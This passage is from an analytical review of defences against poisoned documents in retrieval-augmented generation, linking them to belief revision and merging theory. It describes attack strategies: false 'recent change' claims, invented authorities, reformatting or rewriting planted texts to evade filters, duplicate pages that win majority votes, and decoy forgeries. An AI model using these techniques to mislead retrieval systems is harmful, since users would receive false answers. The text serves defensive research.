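| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 10%, 88% | 30%, 64% | 36%, 66% |
| Astute RAG | 39%, 44% | 64%, 20% | 70%, 23% |
| TrustRAG | 45%, 21% | 68%, 13% | 75%, 14% |
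| ShieldRAG | 57%, 14% | 77%, 5% | 80%, 10% |
| No documents | 56% | 81% | 82% |

All three defences improve greatly on plain RAG, but under this attack the best of them is only about as accurate as a model without retrieval. The argument for ShieldRAG is that it does better than that model when there is no attack. With a clean corpus it scored 63%, 87% and 90%, which is six to eight points higher.

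Memory looks like such a good check in these tests because the models already know most of the answers, as the last row shows. GPT-4o correctly answered 82%, 90% and 94% of the questions in the three collections from memory, and giving it clean documents lowered its accuracy on all three. But people build RAG systems for cases where the model doesn't already know the answers, because the documents are private, obscure or newer than the model. On the less famous facts that Jeripity Venkata tested, where the models' memory was often wrong, a check against memory would have rejected a fair number of true documents.

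Protection also varies sharply from model to model. In *DenialRAG*, Astute RAG cut attack success on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12% for every type of planted text. With GPT-5 mini it left rates of 31% to 77%, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash it changed almost nothing. Astute RAG relies on the model's own judgement of which information is reliable, and some models may simply trust the documents more than themselves. (RobustRAG, which has the model answer from isolated passages and then combines the results, gave more even protection.)

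### Update or lie?

Checking a document against a model's memory has a weakness that a better model would not remove. Suppose the model remembers that a museum opens on Mondays, then reads on a page that the museum stopped doing so last month. The model's training ended before then, so it would have the same memory whether the page is true or a lie. Because the memory is equally probable in both cases, by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds between an update and a lie.

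By contrast, the model's memory of Monday opening counts against a page claiming that the museum has *never* opened on Mondays, because the model would be much less likely to have that memory if the claim were true. An attacker who knows this has good reason to claim that the opening days have changed, rather than that the remembered ones were always wrong.

The GPT-5.5 results fit this account. The model adopted the false answer 40% of the time when the planted text denied the right answer, and 79% when it presented the false one as new. *DenialRAG* offers a second, weaker piece of evidence. Claims of a recent change succeeded about 12 points less often against the stronger models than against the cheaper ones, while outright denials succeeded 30 points less often. But the success rate of plain false statements also fell by about 12 points, so a small drop is not specific to claims of change.

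Memory can still help here, since a model may know that the fact in question doesn't change. One question in *DenialRAG* asks how many episodes were in a television season that ended years ago. A careful reader would demand a good explanation before accepting a new answer to such a question, and the attacks' high success rates suggest that the models often did not.

Astute RAG on GPT-5.2 cut the success rate of claimed changes from an average of 84% to about 6%. This doesn't show that it has solved the problem. A system that never believed any claimed change would do at least as well, because in all these tests the planted text is false and the old answer is still right.

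Attack success rate, the usual measure, doesn't count the true documents that a system wrongly rejects. For example, if 100 pages announce new museum hours, and 97 are true and three are planted, a system that rejects every page gets a perfect score of zero despite being wrong about 97 of them. A system that believes every page is wrong about only three, but its attack success rate is 100%.

None of the defence tests described here includes true updates, so they don't show how often the defences would make a model reject those too. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge as a limitation that their study didn't separate planted text from legitimate corrections. Earlier results suggest that the problem is real, because the Qwen3 model that Li, Chu and colleagues trained to resist wrong statements also accepted fewer corrections. A model that kept using its outdated memory of who holds leadership posts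 would presumably do about as badly as Lewis and colleagues' system did with Wikipedia from the wrong year.

One of Wei and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. Planted texts said that the TV series *The O.C.* had five seasons. ShieldRAG's second search found nothing useful, so the correct answer, four, came from the model's memory alone. Relying on memory was safe here because the series ended in 2007. For a series still on the air, the same procedure could confidently return last year's number.

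### What the attack success rate leaves out

Dahal and Xiong looked at how researchers count successes. For each question they saved four answers: with and without planted texts, each with and without a defence. This let them separate two effects that a single rate combines: the share of questions where the defence turns a false answer into something else (*P*), and the share where the false answer appears only once the defence is switched on (*J*). The fall in attack success is *N* = *P* − *J*.

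With one planted text per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers out of 100 and introduced 20 others. These changes cancelled out, so *N* was zero and attack success stayed at 60%, as it would have if TrustRAG had no effect.

But the count relied on string matching, which treats an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears in the response. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 of the changed responses and found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 supposed new failures were. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When they had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that did from 35 to 11.

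String matching also gives false positives when there is no attack. With no documents planted, the undefended system's response contained the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 cases. Turning on TrustRAG raised this to 29, presumably because its longer comparisons of sources mention more of the possible answers.

The choice of scoring method can even reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG did slightly worse than a version of RobustRAG when string matching was used to count successful attacks (46 against 42), but much better when the judge was used (7 against 20). Dahal and Xiong adapted both defences to a common set-up, so these numbers apply to their versions and not the original systems.

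This weakens the defence results in *DenialRAG*, which used string matching throughout. *DenialRAG* reports that attacks using invented authorities succeeded 51% of the time against TrustRAG, with Llama 3.1 8B tested on Natural Questions. Wei and colleagues, who used a language model as judge, report 3% for the same combination. The two studies differ in other ways, including how often the attack worked without a defence, but the scoring probably explains a good part of the gap. TrustRAG is likely better against a single planted text than *DenialRAG* suggests.

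Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 responses where it gave a clear verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26. When they used it to check whether TrustRAG's answers to unattacked questions were correct, it gave no clear verdict on 147 of 200 answers on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions. So it remains unclear whether TrustRAG keeps its answers useful while resisting attacks.

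A system can also have a low attack success rate because it often fails to answer questions at all. InstructRAG, a defence that asks the model to explain which passages it trusts, did well on the newer models in *DenialRAG*. On GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of instruction-style texts from an average of 94% to about 18%. But when Wei and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B and a clean corpus, it got only 26% of Natural Questions right, against 79% for plain RAG, so some of its apparent resistance on that model must come from failing to answer.

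Telling a model to be careful can make it more likely to endorse a false answer. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the smaller Llama model's endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They do not explain the rise. Developers should at least test such a prompt on the model they plan to use before relying on it.

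### Filters that recognise the test

Many defences try to detect planted documents and remove them before they reach the model. Papers report near-perfect detection for several of these defences. Kumar and Sahaym argue that the filters often detect traces of how researchers built the test documents, and would miss a planted document built differently.

The released PoisonedRAG code starts each planted text with the target question, word for word. Ordinary documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well just by checking for it. Kumar and Sahaym verified that eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted texts of this kind. In another five, the planted texts stood out because of their length or repetition.

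To measure the effect of including the question in a planted text, researchers deleted it from the original planted texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them. RAGuard, the best published content filter the researchers rebuilt, missed 76% of the edited texts, up from 19% of the originals.

A second problem is where to set the threshold. A filter gives each document a suspicion score and removes those above the threshold. Researchers often summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a random planted document scores higher than a random honest one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank documents, and a working filter also needs a well-placed threshold.

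Kumar and Sahaym showed with their own filter that a high AUROC can coexist with a low detection rate. On a medical corpus where the planted texts were much shorter than the honest ones, the filter caught every planted text. When they evened out the lengths, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its existing cut-off. With a new cut-off that removed 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations do not report how many honest documents the filter removes at the cut-off it uses.

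Dahal and Xiong found an even more abrupt failure in two detectors that look for odd patterns in the retriever's scores. Each intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted text per HotpotQA question, but neither intercepted any of the 96 that used five. The detectors presumably failed because the planted texts filled the whole context, leaving no other texts for them to stand out from.

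TrustRAG's clustering step still worked fairly well when the question was deleted from the planted texts, because it detects texts that are similar to each other, not texts that contain the question. When Kumar and Sahaym tested the released code with the original PoisonedRAG texts, all five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter removed every passage for 84. Removing everything is right when every passage is planted, but the model must then answer from memory, so a high score under this attack partly reflects what the model already knew.

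ShieldRAG's first step may also benefit from the shortcut, since it discards passages that share too many words with the question. Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the cut-offs and rewrites the planted texts to stay within them. On HotpotQA, the average number of planted texts that got past this step rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question, and attack success rose from 20% to 27%. The later steps evidently provide much of the protection. However, the attacker did not try to mislead the second search, which already returned planted text for more than half of the questions.

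Kumar and Sahaym's study is small, with 40 test questions per corpus and corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and most of the filters are their own reconstructions. Their two warning signs, a repeated question and unusual length, were misleading in 40 of 90 individual comparisons, so the signs cannot be used to predict which filter will fail on which attack. But a near-perfect detection score is still hard to interpret when the planted texts carry either sign.

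Combining several defences does not necessarily help. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer system that filters incoming documents, re-ranks retrieved documents by trust, and takes a vote among three models from different companies. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. When they changed only the formatting of the planted documents, all 500 they tested got past the filter, and attack success rose to 62%, slightly above the 56% for a system with no defence.

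The other two layers failed because they depended on the same retrieved documents. Mohanty and colleagues had expected these layers to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of what the models read, but on Natural Questions the limit was about one passage in five. Beyond that point, the vote did not protect against the attack. When planted texts filled the context, the three models agreed with one another at a rate of 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

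## What do belief revision and belief merging prescribe?

Many of the defences in the previous section rely on a language model to judge which of several conflicting statements to keep. Logicians have studied rules for that judgement since the 1980s. *Belief revision* covers how one body of beliefs should change when a new statement arrives, and *belief merging* covers how to combine several bodies of beliefs when none takes precedence. Neither theory provides a way to distinguish a true page from a planted one, but each rule rests on an explicit assumption about its sources, which shows how an attacker could exploit the rule.

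### Revising beliefs by a new statement

The dominant theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. No real agent draws every conclusion, but the idealisation keeps the mathematics simple.

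Revising a set of beliefs means adding a new sentence and giving up whatever would contradict it. Suppose an agent believes that the museum is open on Mondays and now has to accept that it is closed. The agent first removes the old belief, a step called contraction, and then adds the new sentence with its consequences. If *K* is the set of beliefs and *p* is the new sentence, the revised set is *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*, where ÷ stands for contraction and ¬*p* for "not *p*".

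AGM has six basic postulates for revision:

- *Closure*: the revised set again contains everything that follows from it.
- *Success*: the revised set contains the new sentence.
- *Inclusion*: it contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together.
- *Vacuity*: if the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them and adds the new sentence.
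- *Consistency*: the revised set is consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.

Under two supplementary postulates, revising by "*p* and *q*" should give the same result as revising by *p* and then adding *q*, as long as *q* is compatible with the result of the first revision. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) stresses that the postulates describe rational revision, so real behaviour may well depart from them. Language models do depart from them, since rewording a question can change their answer.

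The AGM postulates for revision are based on the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up as little as it can, but they require less than that. The encyclopedia describes an operation that satisfies the postulates but discards all old beliefs if the new information conflicts with them. If there is no conflict, it keeps them all. If an agent using this operation believed a museum was open on Mondays and then read that it was closed, it could lose its belief about who wrote *Hamlet*. Logicians have proposed extra conditions to protect unrelated beliefs.

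Even with those conditions, the agent needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory offers limited guidance on where to get one. A language model's own confidence may serve as a rough substitute, since models in the ClashEval experiments gave up an answer more readily when they had assigned it a low probability.

### Why Success is dangerous for retrieved text

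The success postulate assumes that new information is more reliable than the agent's existing beliefs, as Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs*. When this assumption does not hold, Konieczny recommends a different kind of operator.

Success assumes that new information should always be believed, which does not hold for retrieved text. If a system follows Success, an attacker only needs to get a page retrieved for the system to believe it. In the museum example, a system that revises its beliefs one page at a time will believe the dissenting page if it comes last, but will override it with the next page if it comes first. The answer therefore depends on the order in which the retriever lists the pages.

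Konieczny reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang against automatically giving priority to new information. When successive pieces of information describe an unchanging world, they argue, there is no reason to prefer the latest, and any difference in reliability should be expressed as an explicit weight. Konieczny adds that several papers on repeated revision do not seem to distinguish more recent information from more reliable information. Attackers exploit the same confusion when they plant texts that announce a recent change.

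Logicians use a separate operation, called *update*, when the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates how it differs from revision with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone says that there is a book on the table, you can conclude that there is no magazine. You can't conclude this if they say that a book has *since been put* on the table, because the magazine may have been there all along.

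One way to handle facts that change is to attach a time to every sentence. A system can then keep both "open on Mondays in 2024" and "closed on Mondays in 2026", because they are compatible. This is good practice, but it does not help against a lie, because the standard update operators also accept every new sentence.

*Non-prioritised revision* drops Success. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises its beliefs only by sentences it considers credible and ignores all others. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes this as "sacrificing Success for Consistency". Screened revision protects a core set of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. Selective revision lets the agent accept only part of the input, so a system could believe the fourth page about Mondays but not about the price.

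These rules suit retrieved text much better than AGM does, but somebody still has to decide which sentences are credible. The rules also can't take a sentence's source into account, because the credible set contains only sentences. They have to treat "The museum now closes on Mondays" the same way whether the museum or a competitor wrote it.

A system can avoid this problem by accepting that a source makes a claim, rather than accepting the claim itself. "The page at this address lists the museum as closed on Mondays" is true even if the page is wrong, so the system can safely believe it. The system then needs a way to combine sources to work out what several such reports jointly imply.

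### Merging sources of equal standing

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed the standard framework for merging in papers from 1998 to 2002, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez review it in *Logic Based Merging* (2011). Each source contributes a *belief base*, a consistent set of statements. Two sources may contribute identical bases, and both count. An *integrity constraint* states what must hold whatever the sources say, such as a law of physics or a fixed budget. A *merging operator* turns the bases and the constraint into one result, which should satisfy nine postulates:

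| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraint. |
| IC1 | If the constraint is consistent, so is the result. |
| IC2 | If the sources and the constraint are all compatible, the result is simply everything they say. |
| IC3 | Logically equivalent inputs give equivalent results. |
| IC4 | When two sources both satisfy the constraint, the result is compatible with one only if it is compatible with the other. |
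| IC5, IC6 | If two groups of sources, merged separately, allow some of the same outcomes, merging everyone gives exactly those shared outcomes. |
| IC7, IC8 | If a stricter constraint rules out some outcomes, the winning outcomes that remain still win. |

IC4, the fairness postulate, is reasonable for two equally competent experts, but when one page is genuine and the other is planted, it forbids favoring the genuine one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez limit their review to equally reliable sources, and other researchers have added weights or priorities. A system that has information about its sources should use such an extension.

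The best-known operators choose the outcome that is closest to the sources. They work like this:

1. List every combination of answers that the constraint allows.
2. For each combination and each source, count the statements on which they disagree. This count is called the Hamming distance. If a source leaves something open, use whichever reading of it is closest to the combination.
3. Turn the distances for each combination into one score.
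4. Return the combination with the lowest score, or all of them if several tie.

The operators differ in how they score a combination. The *sum* rule adds up the distances. The *max* rule uses only the largest distance, so it keeps the result as close as possible to the source that disagrees with it most. The *leximax* rule also compares the largest distances first, but breaks ties by comparing the second largest, then the third, and so on.

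For the museum, let the first digit be 1 if it is open on Mondays and the second be 1 if entry is free. The answer is 11 on three pages and 00 on one. There is no constraint, so all four combinations are possible.

| Combination | Distance to each of the three pages | Distance to the fourth page | Sum | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (open, free) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 (open, charges) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
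| 01 (closed, free) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 00 (closed, charges) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The sum rule returns 11, the majority's answer. The max rule returns 10 and 01, meaning that the museum is either open on Mondays or free, but not both. None of the four pages contains that claim. Leximax gives the same result as max because it compares the largest distances first, and these are 1 for 10 and 01 but 2 for 11 and 00.

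A single page has therefore changed the result, and adding more honest pages would not change it back. With 99 pages supporting 11 and one supporting 00, the largest distance to any page is still 2 for 11 and 1 for the two compromises, 01 and 10.

The max rule does not satisfy all nine postulates, but leximax does, so satisfying them does not protect against a planted page. The postulates were written with honest disagreement in mind.

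Compromise rules make more sense for wishes than for facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Giving only one of the two disappoints all three equally. The museum example would have the same numbers with one page fewer, but compromise doesn't work there because opening hours are a matter of fact.

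Konieczny and Pino Pérez similarly argue that when doctors recommend different treatments for a patient, it is better to choose one than to blend them. They discuss operators that restrict the result to what at least one source supports, including *leximin*, which compares the smallest distances first. For the museum, *leximin* returns 11 because that combination matches three pages exactly.

Under the sum rule, the honest pages win as long as they outnumber the planted ones. If two pages said 11 and two said 00, every combination would score 4 and the rule would return all of them, which amounts to saying that the pages settle nothing. A system could treat such a tie as a reason to abstain. With a majority of planted pages, the rule returns the lie. (Whether an attacker can manufacture that majority with copies, or gain by misreporting in subtler ways, is the subject of the next section.)

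### What the constraint adds to a vote

When there is no constraint and every page answers every question, the sum rule is just a majority vote on each statement. The constraint matters when statements depend on one another. Suppose three pages also mention whether a free visit on a Monday is possible, which is the case exactly when the museum is both open on Mondays and free:

| | Open on Mondays | Free entry | Free Monday visit possible |
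|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Page B | Yes | No | No |
| Page C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each page is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on merging describes the same pattern, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox, among three judges deciding a contract case. A RAG system that splits an answer into separate claims and takes a vote on each could produce the same inconsistency even if every source were honest.

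A merging operator avoids an inconsistent result by considering only combinations that satisfy the constraint. Here, the sum rule gives each page's version a score of 4. The only other consistent combination, a museum that is closed on Mondays and charges admission, scores 5. The rule selects the lowest score, so it returns all three pages' versions and leaves open whether a free visit is possible. That seems right, since each page disagrees with both of the others.

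### Keeping the largest consistent subsets

Another family of operators, called *formula-based*, works with the sentences themselves. These operators put all the sources' sentences into one set, which is usually inconsistent, and find its *maximal consistent subsets*. Each of these subsets contains the constraint, is consistent, and would become inconsistent if any other sentence from the set were added. The simplest operator returns whatever holds in all of these subsets, plus the knowledge that at least one of them is correct.

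In the museum example, the set contains only the sentences "open", "free", "closed" and "charges". A set contains each sentence only once, so the three agreeing pages count no more than the one page that contradicts them. There are four maximal consistent subsets, one for each combination of "open" or "closed" with "free" or "charges", so the operator returns no information.

These operators can also give different results for logically equivalent inputs, which violates IC3. If each page's two claims were joined in a single sentence, "open and free" or "closed and charges", there would be only two maximal consistent subsets and no mixed combinations.

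Ignoring repetition, as this rule does, can help. Schuster and colleagues showed that a second copy of a table strongly swayed language models even when both copies came from the same user, and the rule would give the second copy no weight. But it also gives no weight to independent agreement. In the encyclopedia's example, three of four medical experts consider vaccine A effective and one does not, yet the subsets leave the question undecided.

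Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a remedy, which is to keep only the subsets that best fit the sources. One version selects those compatible with the largest number of bases. For the museum, that leaves "open" and "free", which fit three pages, but it also brings back the power of copies. (A later defence, ReliabilityRAG, applies a related idea to whole documents, looking for a large group that do not contradict one another.)

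### Where to put the model's own knowledge

Merging offers three places for what a model remembers. It can be the constraint, it can be a base that the document revises, or it can be one base among several. Suppose the model remembers 11 and the retriever returns either one page saying 00 or two. With Hamming distance and the sum rule, the results are:

| Role of memory | One page says 00 | Two pages say 00 | Fails when |
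|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint | 11 | 11 | The facts have changed, or memory was wrong |
| A base, with the page as the constraint | 00 | 00 | The page is false |
| One base among several | No answer, all four tie | 00 | False or copied pages outnumber the rest |

If the model's memory is the constraint, IC0 guarantees that the merged result keeps everything in memory, even where the context contradicts it. Instructing a model to answer from its own knowledge aims at roughly the same result, although models follow such instructions imperfectly.

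If the document is the constraint, the merged result always includes what the document says, as in AGM revision. Konieczny and Pino Pérez cite a theorem that if an operator satisfies the nine merging postulates, then merging a single base under a constraint is an AGM revision of that base by the constraint. AGM's success postulate, which requires the revised beliefs to include the new information, corresponds to IC0, which requires the merged result to satisfy the constraint.

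The theorem also shows how minimal change works. If the only new information on the page is that the museum is closed on Mondays, the possible results are 01 and 00. Because 01 is closer to the remembered 11, the model would change its belief about Mondays but still believe that entry is free.

Language models often behave much like this when a single document contradicts them, as they did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The rule doesn't work when the documents contradict one another, because together they cannot form a consistent constraint. The system would have to merge the documents first, then revise its memory to fit the result.

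Astute RAG comes close to treating memory as one more base, but it leaves the weighing to the model. A merging rule that treats memory as a base lets it break ties. If two pages gave 11 and two gave 00, a remembered 11 would make 11 the result. But the rule counts memory as an independent source, which it may not be, and memory still cannot be used to distinguish a real change from an invented one.

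A system can give different parts of its knowledge different roles. The constraint should include arithmetic and the meanings of words, which no document could correctly contradict, but not opening hours or prices.

### Merging film reviews

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used a merging operator directly with language models. The aim was to summarise film reviews without hiding disagreement between critics. The data covered 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 reviews per film and 21 words per review.

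In their system, the language model Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about each of seven aspects of the film, such as plot, performances and pacing. An operator based on Hamming distance and the sum rule then merges the critics' verdicts. Finally, another language model turns the merged verdict on each aspect into a sentence and combines the sentences into a summary.

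The comparison system, Fusion-of-N, gave all the reviews to the model at once and asked it to combine them. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries on several criteria. The table shows the scores, out of ten, for how clearly each summary expressed disagreement among the reviewers.

| Model writing the summary | All reviews at once | Merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
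| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging greatly improved the two Llama models' scores, made little difference to the Qwen models and lowered GPT-5's score. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that explicit merging makes performance more stable across models. That is fair for the smaller models, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging, because a much larger model has already read the reviews, and the model writing the summary gets seven short statements instead of dozens of reviews. In the one film they show in detail, both Llama models responded to the full set of reviews with programming code or instructions instead of a summary.

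The claim that merging avoids collapsing disagreement into a majority view also has a problem. The operator has no constraint linking the seven aspects, so it minimizes the total distance for each one separately. For pacing, that total is smallest when the merged verdict matches the view of most critics. (If the critics' scores are graded, the average decides.) The method is therefore a majority vote on each aspect, and unless the critics split exactly evenly, the writing model is not told that they disagreed about the pacing. It can still write that a film has strong performances and a weak plot, and GPT-4.1 probably gave credit for that kind of contrast.

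The study included no planted reviews, so it does not test resistance to attackers, nor does it claim to. Summarizing opinions also differs from answering factual questions. If most critics dislike a film, a summary that reports this is correct, but most pages about a museum can be wrong. One fake review among 94 has little influence under the sum rule, but a RAG system may read only five passages, so one fake could have more influence there. And because a language model reads every review before the merging starts, a planted instruction could corrupt the verdicts that the operator receives, which no merging rule can repair afterwards.

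### Withdrawing a document

Sometimes a model has already read a document by the time it is found to have been planted. The system then needs contraction, which removes a belief without asserting its opposite. If a page saying the museum is closed turns out to be forged, that removes one reason to believe the museum is closed, but it does not show that the museum is open.

AGM's rules for contraction can restore beliefs that came only from a discredited source. The *Recovery* postulate requires that if an agent removes a belief and later adds it again, everything lost with it comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on revision gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later says that she had a child, Recovery restores the belief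 in both a son and a daughter, although only the novel supported it. Similarly, after a system rejects a planted document's claims, accepting one true statement could restore the false ones. A system can avoid this by storing an explicit list of the statements it accepted and working out their consequences afresh each time.

Language models have a different problem. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether ten open-weight models can keep a conclusion when one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the answer is B. When the user withdraws the statement that B has priority, the answer is still B because B has the highest score.

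All ten models got the original question right. After the withdrawal, they answered correctly only 46.7% of the time on average when the answer should have stayed the same, but 93.1% of the time when it should have changed. They seem to have dropped the answer because one reason for it was withdrawn. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the corresponding figures were 30.9% and 81.3%. On bAbI, a set of questions about changing situations, the models instead did slightly worse when the answer should have changed.

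Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling five of them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of problems in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Training on examples of withdrawals added 31 to 53 points on the kind of problem the models had trained on. But training on the candidate task added only two to six points on the other three kinds, so the models may have learned the format of each task more than a general skill.

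This matters for any defence that flags a bad document in the middle of a conversation. If three pages say that a museum is open and the system finds that one is forged, the other two still support the answer, but a model told to disregard the forgery may abandon the answer anyway. An attacker might exploit this by planting an easily detected forgery that supports the correct answer, so that exposing the forgery discredits the answer. Deleting the document and asking the question again in a new context is probably safer, because the model then sees neither the forgery nor its own earlier answer.

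## Can a dishonest source manipulate a merging rule?

A dishonest source can manipulate a merging rule by misreporting its position or by submitting the same claim many times under different names. Misreporting works against only some rules, and logicians have worked out which. Repetition works against any rule that counts sources, and it suits an attacker who can easily plant documents.

### When does misreporting pay?

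Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, call an operator *strategy-proof* if no source can get a result it likes better by reporting anything other than its true base. They suppose that the source knows the rule and everyone else's base. Since a base reveals only which outcomes a source accepts, they also need a measure of how much it likes a result. They mainly use three such *satisfaction indexes*:

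- The *weak drastic index* is 1 if the result includes at least one outcome that the source accepts, and 0 otherwise.
- The *strong drastic index* is 1 if the source accepts every outcome in the result, and 0 otherwise.
- The *probabilistic index* is the share of outcomes in the result that the source accepts.

In their example, three friends are planning a holiday. Three digits describe each option. The first is 1 for a long holiday, the second is 1 for the seaside and the third is 1 for the mountains. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. They merge these wishes using Hamming distance and the sum rule. The table leaves out the four outcomes that score 3 or more.

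| Outcome | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Sum, honest | Sum, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (short, at home) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 (short, mountains) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 (long, seaside) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 (long, both) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If Marie is honest, three outcomes tie, including the long seaside holiday (110), which she doesn't want. She can eliminate it by pretending that she would not accept 111 either. 111 would not have won anyway, but it differs from 110 in only one digit, so accepting it puts 110 closer to her stated wishes. After the lie, only 000 and 001 remain. Her strong index rises from 0 to 1 and her probabilistic index from 2/3 to 1, while her weak index stays at 1.

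Whether a lie like this can work depends on the operator:

| Operator | When misreporting cannot help |
|---|---|
| Drastic distance, any scoring rule | Always, on all three indexes |
| Hamming distance, sum | When the source's base is complete; on the two drastic indexes, also when there are only two bases and no constraint |
| Hamming distance, leximax | Only on the strong index, with two bases, a complete base and no constraint |
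| All maximal consistent subsets | Always on the two drastic indexes, but not on the probabilistic one |

The *drastic distance* is 0 if a source accepts an outcome and 1 if it does not, however close the outcome is to one the source accepts. With the sum rule, this works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Marie's trick fails here because withdrawing her support for 111 does not change the score of 110.

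A base is *complete* if it accepts exactly one outcome. Suppose a source with a complete base reports honestly and its outcome loses to a rival. The honest report already puts the rival at a disadvantage equal to its full distance from the source's outcome. A false report cannot increase that disadvantage, because going directly from the false report to the rival is never longer than going through the source's outcome, so the rival stays ahead of the source's outcome.

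Leximax rewards exaggeration because it picks a compromise between the reports. Suppose an honest page says 111 and a second source wants 001. If that source reports 001, leximax returns 011 and 101, which are halfway between the two reports. If it reports 000 instead, the midpoint moves towards 000, and leximax returns six results, including 001.

Everaere and colleagues relate these results to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If a voting rule can elect any of three or more options and voters never gain by misreporting their preferences, then one voter must decide every result. The theorem does not fully apply to merging because sources do not rank all the outcomes and the result can contain several. But none of the operators in the table is strategy-proof in general if a source that can't get an outcome it accepts still cares how close the result is to its base.

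### A strategy-proof rule can still return a lie

Strategy-proofness means that lying about one's position gains nothing over stating it honestly. For a planted document, the relevant position is what the attacker wants the model to accept, which need not be what the attacker believes. A competitor who wants visitors to think that the museum is closed on Mondays and charges for entry has the complete base 00. The theorem implies that, under the sum rule, no other single page would serve the competitor better than one that states exactly those two claims. It does not limit how much influence these false claims have.

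The definition also compares one report with another from the same source, so it does not cover a party that submits several. In the museum example, let three honest pages say 11 and let the competitor plant copies of the page that says 00. The sum rule gives these scores, with the lowest winning:

| Outcome | Three planted copies | Four planted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (open, free) | 6 | 8 |
| 10 (open, charges) | 6 | 7 |
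| 01 (closed, free) | 6 | 7 |
| 00 (closed, charges) | 6 | 6 |

Three copies of the false report leave every outcome tied, and a fourth makes the lie win. Copying also works under the drastic distance, which no single misreport can exploit. There, three copies produce a tie between 11 and 00, and a fourth makes 00 win.

The same distinction applies to numbers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median but could have ruined the average. A RAG system that took the median of several ticket prices would therefore resist one page with an absurd price, but it would return the attacker's price if the attacker wrote most of the pages.

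### When does counting sources find the truth?

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem. As Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, states it, the theorem concerns voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and they decide independently. A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. (To avoid ties, take odd numbers of voters.)

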